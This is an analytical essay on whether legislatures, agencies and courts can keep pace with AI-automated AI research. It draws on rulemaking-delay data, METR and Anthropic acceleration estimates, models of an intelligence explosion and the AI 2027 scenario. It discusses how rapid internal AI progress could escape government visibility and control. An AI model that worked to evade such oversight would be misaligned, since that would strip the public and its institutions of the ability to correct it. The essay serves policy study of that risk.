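# Whether human institutions can keep pace with, and push back against, self-improving AI development

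## The question, and how slowly law normally moves

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their own AI systems to help build the next ones, and they hand over more of the work with each generation. If AI systems come to do nearly all of that research, can a legislature, an agency, a court or a treaty still change its course in time? If the models inside one company began improving far faster than before, in a way that would alarm the public if it knew, someone outside the company would have to find out. Someone would also need to have or obtain the legal power to intervene, and the order would have to take effect before the systems it covered became obsolete. Governments usually need years to complete these steps.

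Automated AI research is AI research and development that AI systems carry out themselves, with little or no human supervision. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and calls the extreme case full automation. Its findings come from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, with staff of the leading AI companies among the participants. The group discussed an intelligence explosion, a sharp AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now. They worried that people would oversee less of the research and have less time to notice and respond to its results. OpenAI has announced the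 goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Keeping pace with AI development and pushing back against it are different abilities, though discussions of AI policy often conflate them. Keeping pace means understanding what is happening and adapting to it in time. Pushing back means making developers do something they would not choose, such as delaying a training run or opening their records to inspectors. A government can have either ability without the other. For example, a well-staffed testing institute might follow every advance at the frontier but have no power to stop one, and a legislature might ban a practice that its members barely understand.

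The response lag is the time from the first clear warning of a problem to a measure that is in force. Officials can shorten it if they have standing authority, which is legal power granted in advance that they can use without a new law. But the warning may come late or never if visibility is poor. Visibility is how much people outside a company, above all governments, can find out about what happens inside it. Toner and colleagues' participants thought an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems began operating in the world. Even with good visibility and standing authority, officials still need a chokepoint, which is a scarce, visible input, such as uranium or advanced chips, through which a government can control an activity.

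### Four versions of the worry

Before there was an AI industry to regulate, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that people might be too slow to control their machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may sooner or later understand any machine they build, but argued that they may do so long after it has finished its task. Human slowness can cancel human control, just as a driver who sees a wall can still hit it before the brakes take effect. Wiener's evidence was modest. He cited programs that learned checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat the people who had programmed them. But his argument requires only that a machine be faster than its makers, not cleverer.

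Wiener also borrowed a distinction from neurology between paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, and locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles work but send no signal about the body's position, so the patient falls. Someone in charge of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until too late. A government that controlled the supply of advanced chips but could not see what companies did with them would have the same problem.

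I. J. Good (1962), a British statistician and early computer scientist, imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which there would be an "explosive development in science". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the better-known version, makes the argument more tightly. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, a line that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints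 along with the central passage. The argument doesn't specify how long each round of design would take, which is what matters most for a legislature.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, started from government instead. *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge's book of 1980, described a double bind that now carries the author's name. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, pointed out that Collingridge never wrote the dilemma down as a formal argument, and reconstructed it. With the conditions for control that Collingridge placed in front of it, it goes roughly like this:

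1. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are or will be, and must be able to change the technology.
2. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so.
3. Once a technology is mature, people know its harms, but so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.
4. Every attempt at control comes either while the technology is young or once it is mature.
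5. Therefore every attempt at control founders, either on ignorance or on entrenchment.

Collingridge's example was the automobile. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded gasoline. By the time the damage was obvious, whole economies depended on cars.

The argument is valid, so critics have to dispute its premises. Croy disputes the fourth, arguing that most technologies spend a long time in a middle stage when people can predict some consequences and can still change some things. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, uses forty years of environmental and safety regulation to dispute the second and third premises. New technologies often do harm through old mechanisms, such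 as pollutants whose chemistry scientists already understand. Regulators have also tightened the rules on entrenched technologies many times, for example by imposing controls on cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. On this account, civil aviation and nuclear power became safe because a small number of competent operators ran them and built in redundant precautions.

So the strong form of the dilemma is historically false, but it is less clear whether it is false for automated AI research. The UCLA article acknowledges that catching up late counts as success only where the damage is gradual and reversible. It also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that rules tend to miss their target. And Croy's reply depends on a middle period in which people learn about a technology while they can still change it. That period lasted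 decades for the automobile but might last only months in an intelligence explosion, which would make the fourth premise much closer to true.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his advice, which included keeping several technical options open and favoring many small units over a few huge ones. Croy objects that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without the predictions that Collingridge ruled out. This objection seems right as a criticism of a general rule, but Croy also accepts that dangers people can foresee with some confidence can justify developing a technology slowly.

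The most recent of the four versions comes from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, "if anything, slowing down", with legislatures in gridlock and agencies less and less able to finish rules. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. This tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern is called the pacing problem. It differs from Collingridge's complaint because it would remain even if everyone knew a technology's harms from the first day, since writing the rule would still take too long. Peter French, in the foreword to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), warned that a widening lag would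 eventually turn law and ethics into an "irrelevant antique".

### How long rules and statutes take

The best figures on how long a single agency takes to make rules come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months. The shortest took 15 months, and the longest, a rule on scaffolding at construction sites, took about 19 years, from 1977 to 1996. On average, 39 of the 93 months came after OSHA had published a proposal, so more than half the time passed before the public saw a draft. These figures understate the full response time because they count from when OSHA publicly took up the subject, which may be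 long after the first warning.

OSHA is probably slower than most agencies, because courts hold its rules to an unusually demanding standard of review and it must show, industry by industry, that each rule is technically and economically feasible. The figures also give little support to Marchant's claim of a slowdown. Standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, and GAO saw no clear trend. Outside pressure seemed to speed things up. The nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took about 55 months on average, though Congress had also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps in at least three of those cases.

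OSHA can also respond to urgent hazards by issuing an emergency temporary standard without going through the normal process. As of a 2012 GAO report, it had not done so since 1983 because it found the evidence the statute requires too hard to assemble. OSHA has found it easier to enforce every employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards. In 2009 it cited a large retailer under that duty without needing a new rule, but only after a holiday crowd had crushed a worker to death.

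Legislatures can be quicker than OSHA, at least once a bill exists. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, then the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on the text. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024), this took an average of 17 months in the 2019–2024 term for laws agreed at first reading and 39 months for those that went to a second. The same service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) puts 86% of adopted proposals in the faster group. Weighting the two averages by these shares gives about 20 months. That excludes the Commission's drafting time before the proposal and any grace period after adoption before companies have to comply.

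For the US Congress, the odds of passage are more informative than an average duration, because a bill that fails to pass within a two-year Congress lapses and its sponsors must start again. The research service's *The work of the 116th Congress* counts 16,601 bills and resolutions introduced in the Congress of 2019–2021, of which 2% became law. Many of the rest were never serious attempts, and some passed as part of larger bills, so 2% understates the chances of a measure with real backing. Even so, Roll Call's *It can take years for a lawmaker to get a bill enacted* (2018) found that fewer than a third of sitting House members had a bill of theirs signed in their first term.

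Courts are also slow. When a federal appeals court ruled on the government's antitrust case against Microsoft in 2001, some of the conduct in question was six years old, which the judges called an eternity in the computer industry.

Congress can move in weeks when it wants to. The American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion pandemic relief package, passed in March 2021, less than three months after the new Congress first met, as Quorum's *First 100 Days 119th Congress* recounts. One party held the presidency and both chambers, and the emergency was obvious, yet no one from the other party voted for the bill. The law also mainly paid out money, so it is rather weak evidence that Congress could restrain a powerful industry as quickly.

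### Why some of the delay is deliberate

Much of this time goes to procedures that legislators created on purpose. Before OSHA can issue a standard, it must publish its proposal, take public comments and hold a public hearing if anyone requests one. An administrative law judge presides over the hearing and may let the parties cross-examine witnesses. White House budget staff review the text before publication. Once the rule is final, people harmed by it have 60 days to ask a court to review it. Defenders of the process told GAO that it is "intentionally deliberative", a way of weighing worker protection against the burden on employers.

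The US Constitution also slows legislation. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes the two-chamber design as a balance between popular majorities and the interests of the states. Voters can replace the whole House in one election but only a third of the Senate, so a swing in opinion has to last through more than one election to replace both chambers.

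These steps bring in facts that officials lack, which matters more when the technology is new, and they give the losing side a reason to accept the result. They also make rules harder to overturn. The fastest of the 58 standards, a wholesale 1989 update of the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances, took OSHA about 15 months, but a court later threw out all of it.

Rules adopted quickly can also go unrevised for decades. To get protections in place fast, Congress gave the newly created OSHA two years to adopt existing industry and federal standards wholesale, without public comment. Hundreds of requirements took effect this way. Some four decades later, GAO found that the vast majority had never been changed, even though the machinery they governed had changed. To revise any of them, OSHA had to go through the slow procedure that Congress had let it skip the first time.

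## How fast automated AI research could move

A rule that takes seven years to write can still arrive in time if the technology it governs changes slowly, so whether lawmaking is too slow depends on the speed of AI research. AI systems have taken over a large part of that research since early 2025. It is harder to establish how much this has sped up AI progress, and harder still to predict its speed under full automation, which depends on a few quantities that researchers have barely begun to measure.

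### What the companies count

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. The figure counts lines of code that went into production, so it doesn't show who had the ideas behind them or how much time they saved. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

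In a July 2026 note, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, estimated how much researchers' output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. One set of assumptions gave a factor of about 2.3 to 2.7. The true figure would be lower if AI systems write wordier code than people do, or if much of the new code does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though Anthropic thought the real number was somewhat lower. METR (2026) considered an earlier survey of Anthropic staff weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

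*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure closest to automated AI research in the strict sense. It reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper's co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The rise is steep, but it covers five months at one company, and people still supervised about three quarters of the work more closely. Other companies have been vaguer. The paper quotes OpenAI as saying that AI assistance is used in "practically all parts of the company", which doesn't show how much of the work AI does.

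METR also measures AI systems from the outside, by the length of the software tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. A model's score is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3 Opus managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A model released a year later managed an hour and a half, and one released a year after that managed 12 hours. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of METR's current tasks. The doubling time for task length has fallen from seven months to about four by Anthropic's estimate, or three by Chan and colleagues' estimate. Unlike much of research, though, these tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

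### Whether progress itself has sped up

All of these numbers could rise without better models arriving any sooner. Scores on independent benchmarks are a more direct test, but they can start rising faster for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code then, so automation is an unlikely cause. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

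The best evidence of a later speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and headcount. They used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, so any acceleration they found came on top of the one Epoch had dated to April 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as during the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025.

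Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The finding also concerns well-specified tasks, whereas a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* used real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the six models tested, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up, so outsiders cannot check part of the case.

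People who followed only released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Anthropic also said less in public than in private. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double in the risk report it published in August. In an unpublished version that METR was allowed to read, it gave a central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than double.

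The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

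Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also explains why researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the algorithmic one, or four to nine times. Working faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that after several months at the new pace, researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

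Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would speed up overall progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing among its staff, or about a 40-fold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this and guessed that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. METR's later finding seems to support the lower figures, since it is hard to believe that the staff were working 40 times faster by October.

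### The feedback loop

So far people still direct most of the work. An intelligence explosion would require a loop that feeds itself:

1. A company trains a model that can do its researchers' work.
2. It runs many copies of the model on chips it already has, so its research workforce grows without any hiring.
3. This workforce finds better algorithms, training data and code.
4. The improvements yield a model that does research better, or does the same research on fewer chips, and the company puts it to work at once.

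AI systems could also help design better chips, but new chips need factories and data centers, which take years to build. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because it has no such delay. To estimate the workforce in step 2, they start with the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) that OpenAI can generate per day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that all the chips are used to run the AI researchers, with none left for their experiments.

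Each improvement in AI software enlarges the automated research workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is larger. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, a doubling of efficiency adds more research capacity than the next doubling requires, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the pace of progress holds steady, and if r is below 1, it slows.

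Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Software quality, A, grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ says how much additional researchers add: at λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the output, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β. In the simplest case, where λ = 1, the factor becomes 2^(1/r−1). That is 0.79 for r = 1.5 and 1.19 for r = 0.8.

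These factors look close to 1, but they compound. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

| | 1st doubling | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 4.5 months | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| r = 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| r = 0.8 | 4.5 months | 7.6 | 12.7 | 21.4 |

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The European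 Union takes slightly longer than 17 months, on average, to pass a proposed law.

The calculation depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2.6, which implies that each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes λ to be at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate effort and need coordinating. Chan and colleagues include the same problem among their frictions. With λ held at 1 and r kept at its average of 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. With λ held at 1 and β kept at 1.01, r drops to 0.99 and progress does not accelerate at all. The first correction seems more reasonable, because refitting the data with a lower λ would probably lower β too. Still, the simple model gives a rough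 idea of the timescale at best.

### Four things that could slow it down

Diminishing returns are already part of r. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, and AI could turn out the same way. The evidence that it won't is weak. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some of what looks like better software may have worked only because the models were getting bigger. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains at high levels of computing power than at low ones. In a loop that ran on a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower than the historical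 estimates. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would raise r.

Computing power is perhaps the most important unknown, because researchers have to test their ideas, and a company with 20 million AI researchers and no spare chips would face long waits to run experiments. Chan and colleagues summarize the limited data in Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, an intelligence explosion through software alone is not possible. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion, so the company still cannot run more tests at the necessary scale. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments do need to grow like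 this. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and AI researchers could work on improving those methods, but some ideas that succeed in small models fail in large ones.

Training data could also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by letting models practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research also consists of such problems. The approach works less well in biology, where experiments are slow and noisy.

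Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people had to do even a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Human code review became a bottleneck there once Claude was writing most of the code.

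Choosing what to work on is the part of research most likely to stay with people. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the replies. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments at which the person had chosen well, however, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That would explain how research could speed up greatly while people still set its direction, but it falls short of the full automation that the model with r assumes. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical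 work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will be automated last.

Finally, some steps take time no matter how clever the researcher is. Training runs can last three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given level of capability sooner. It is unclear how much time either method can save.

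Ord's analysis bears mainly on this last friction. Taken literally, the simple model predicts that efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date, after about 22 months if r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nobody believes that, and Ord shows that it can't happen if there is any lower limit on the generation time, his term for the time it takes to go once around the loop. The company then completes only finitely many rounds by any given date, and each round adds a finite amount. Progress can still be extraordinarily fast, but efficiency stays finite however much each round adds.

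There seems very likely to be a limit to how short the loop can get. A model can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would soon run out. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through phases. Growth speeds up while machines replace people and the loop shortens, continues at a steady but much higher rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and flattens out as it nears some ceiling. Even the steady phase could be too fast for a government to keep up with, depending on how high that rate is.

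Most of the evidence on how strongly any of these four frictions is slowing research today is private. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most relevant evidence available because METR saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind the finding.

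### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former staff of frontier companies and nine academics. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI would progress from coding assistants to systems that run whole research projects, but disagreed about when this would happen and how explosive it would be, with academics more skeptical than people at the frontier companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of such research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them.

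The team invited 182 people, many of whom had published on self-improving AI or been recommended by earlier participants, so the sample probably overstates how seriously the average AI researcher took the idea. The gap between academics and company staff is hard to interpret because company researchers see the internal models but also work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress. The interviews are most useful for the reasoning they record. They took place before most of the automation that Anthropic has since reported.

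Expectations have changed a lot since then. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) projected that if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". About a year later, Chan and colleagues extrapolated from METR's newer task lengths and estimated that AI would reach tasks of several months by mid-2028. That estimate assumes that performance on software tasks carries over to research and that task lengths keep doubling every three months well past the longest task METR can currently measure.

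Close observers have also underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. After METR's report, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

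Both extrapolations rely on a short run of data from a single company. Todd's also assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the first quarter was, though companies presumably automate the easiest tasks first. Cotra's assumes that gains will keep compounding despite the frictions above. More data of the same kind would be of limited help because, as Ord shows, one cannot tell from any finite series of growth figures whether a process will explode or level off. I would not read much into the exact dates, but forecasts so far have mostly erred by predicting too little progress.

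## The argument that governments would become secondary, and the replies

If AI progress does speed up sharply, a long line of writers expects governments to become bystanders. At its strongest, their argument makes three separate claims:

1. Governments could not react in time, because the systems a rule covered would be obsolete before it took effect.
2. They could not see what was happening, because it would happen inside a few companies.
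3. They could not enforce a decision, because whoever controlled the most capable AI could evade or overpower them.

Any one of these claims, if completely true, would be enough to show that governments would become secondary. But they depend on different facts, and some of the people best known for the argument made only one or two of the claims.

### Reacting in time

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the boldest version of the first claim in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that machines more intelligent than people would set off "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and that a new era might begin within a month or two, or even a day or two. He argued by analogy with animals, which adapt only as fast as natural selection allows. People can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and he expected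 still faster minds to leave people behind in the same way. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that this dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. The idea's links to science fiction don't make it wrong, but Vinge's analogy gives no reason to expect the change to take days rather than decades.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the role of governments would depend on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it. If this takes decades, governments can set up new institutions and learn from their mistakes. If it takes months or years, they can use existing institutions but will struggle to build new ones. If it takes minutes, hours or days, the outcome depends entirely on preparations made beforehand. The estimates for automated AI research mostly fall in the range of months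 or years.

An agency that wrote a rule in 12 months would be unusually fast. If AI progress became ten times faster, those 12 months would contain ten years of progress at today's pace, about the difference between the systems of 2016, which predate the transformer, and those of 2026. OSHA takes 93 months on average, which would contain more than 77 years of progress at today's pace.

The tenfold pace would arrive gradually, however. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, software efficiency would double about 3.7 times in the first 12 months after full automation, compared with 2.7 times at today's pace. A rule begun on the first day and finished a year later would therefore be only about five months' worth of progress further behind than usual. The next five months would bring another two years' worth of progress at today's pace, so a government that waited several months for clearer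 evidence would fall much further behind than one that started at once.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast more broadly that AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they compress the inventions and crises of the last hundred years into the ten years after 1925. The first atomic test then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. History would take the same course, only faster, if everything sped up equally, but human thought and institutional calendars would not speed up much. They therefore suggest imagining instead a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

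Their forecast rests on AI research effort growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that once AI research effort matches the human total, it would grow at least 25-fold a year. They accept that fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products, and argue that most benefits and harms come only with adoption, which takes decades. Electricity did not make factories much more productive until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings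 and reorganize the work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis by arguing that many steps lie between a more capable model and its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many of them, even if AI systems start improving themselves. On this view, governments need to keep up only with hospitals, banks and employers, which change what they do much more slowly than laboratories develop AI.

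This is a good answer when harm can come only after organizations adopt AI, as is mostly the case with jobs, but a weaker one when harm can come sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the labor market but not of AI's dangers. They write that an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Chan and colleagues think defenders might keep pace in cybersecurity, where both sides work with software. They are less hopeful about biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture, ship and administer every dose of a vaccine.

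Slow adoption does little to delay automated AI research either. The company that builds a model is its first user, so no outside customer has to trust the model or reorganize around it. The work is almost entirely digital, and nobody has better data on how it is done than the company.

In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan still expected nothing dramatic from automating individual tasks. Many software teams now let AI write almost all their code, yet they still need engineers, and they release products only moderately faster. People keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, and this bottleneck keeps them in control. But Narayanan singled out the closed loop, in which AI develops its own successor, as a case where the balance "can break". Narayanan thinks regulating this loop would be better than regulating computing power. In 2025 Narayanan and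 Kapoor had written that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impacts. METR's assessment, published several weeks after the note, also counts against the expectation that tasks can be delegated without speeding up progress, although people were still directing most of the research at Anthropic.

Governments could also use AI to read evidence, draft rules and run inspections. MacAskill and Moorhouse favor this, but expect human judgment and institutional schedules to still limit how fast governments can act. A government would also have to get its AI from the companies it was trying to oversee, or from their rivals.

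The first claim holds in a narrower form, that ordinary lawmaking would be too slow if AI progress ran at roughly ten times its present speed. Whether it will is uncertain. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli finds that a self-sustaining acceleration through software alone occurs in 49% of simulations. Even then, governments could still act through officials who already had standing authority, or through pre-set triggers, which are rules that start a measure automatically when a threshold is crossed. Chan and colleagues and Bostrom give much the same advice, that governments must prepare in advance and activate the preparations as evidence comes in.

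### Seeing inside the companies

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how officials might learn that AI research was speeding up. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a model that greatly speeds up its research and keeps the model for internal use. The only people who know what it can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and foreign spies. By April 2027, the next model does in a day work that people need several days to check.

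In the scenario, OpenBrain briefs the White House, partly because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop it. The president receives a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalization, listens to advisers from the technology industry, and settles for extra security requirements in a defense contract. The executive branch knows enough to intervene but chooses not to. Congress, the courts and voters have no chance to object because they don't know there is a decision to make.

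Most people and policymakers may also fail to notice even a dramatic acceleration in AI development in its early stages, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. A much better model may not look much different to someone who uses AI to write emails. Commentators might then declare automated research another empty promise.

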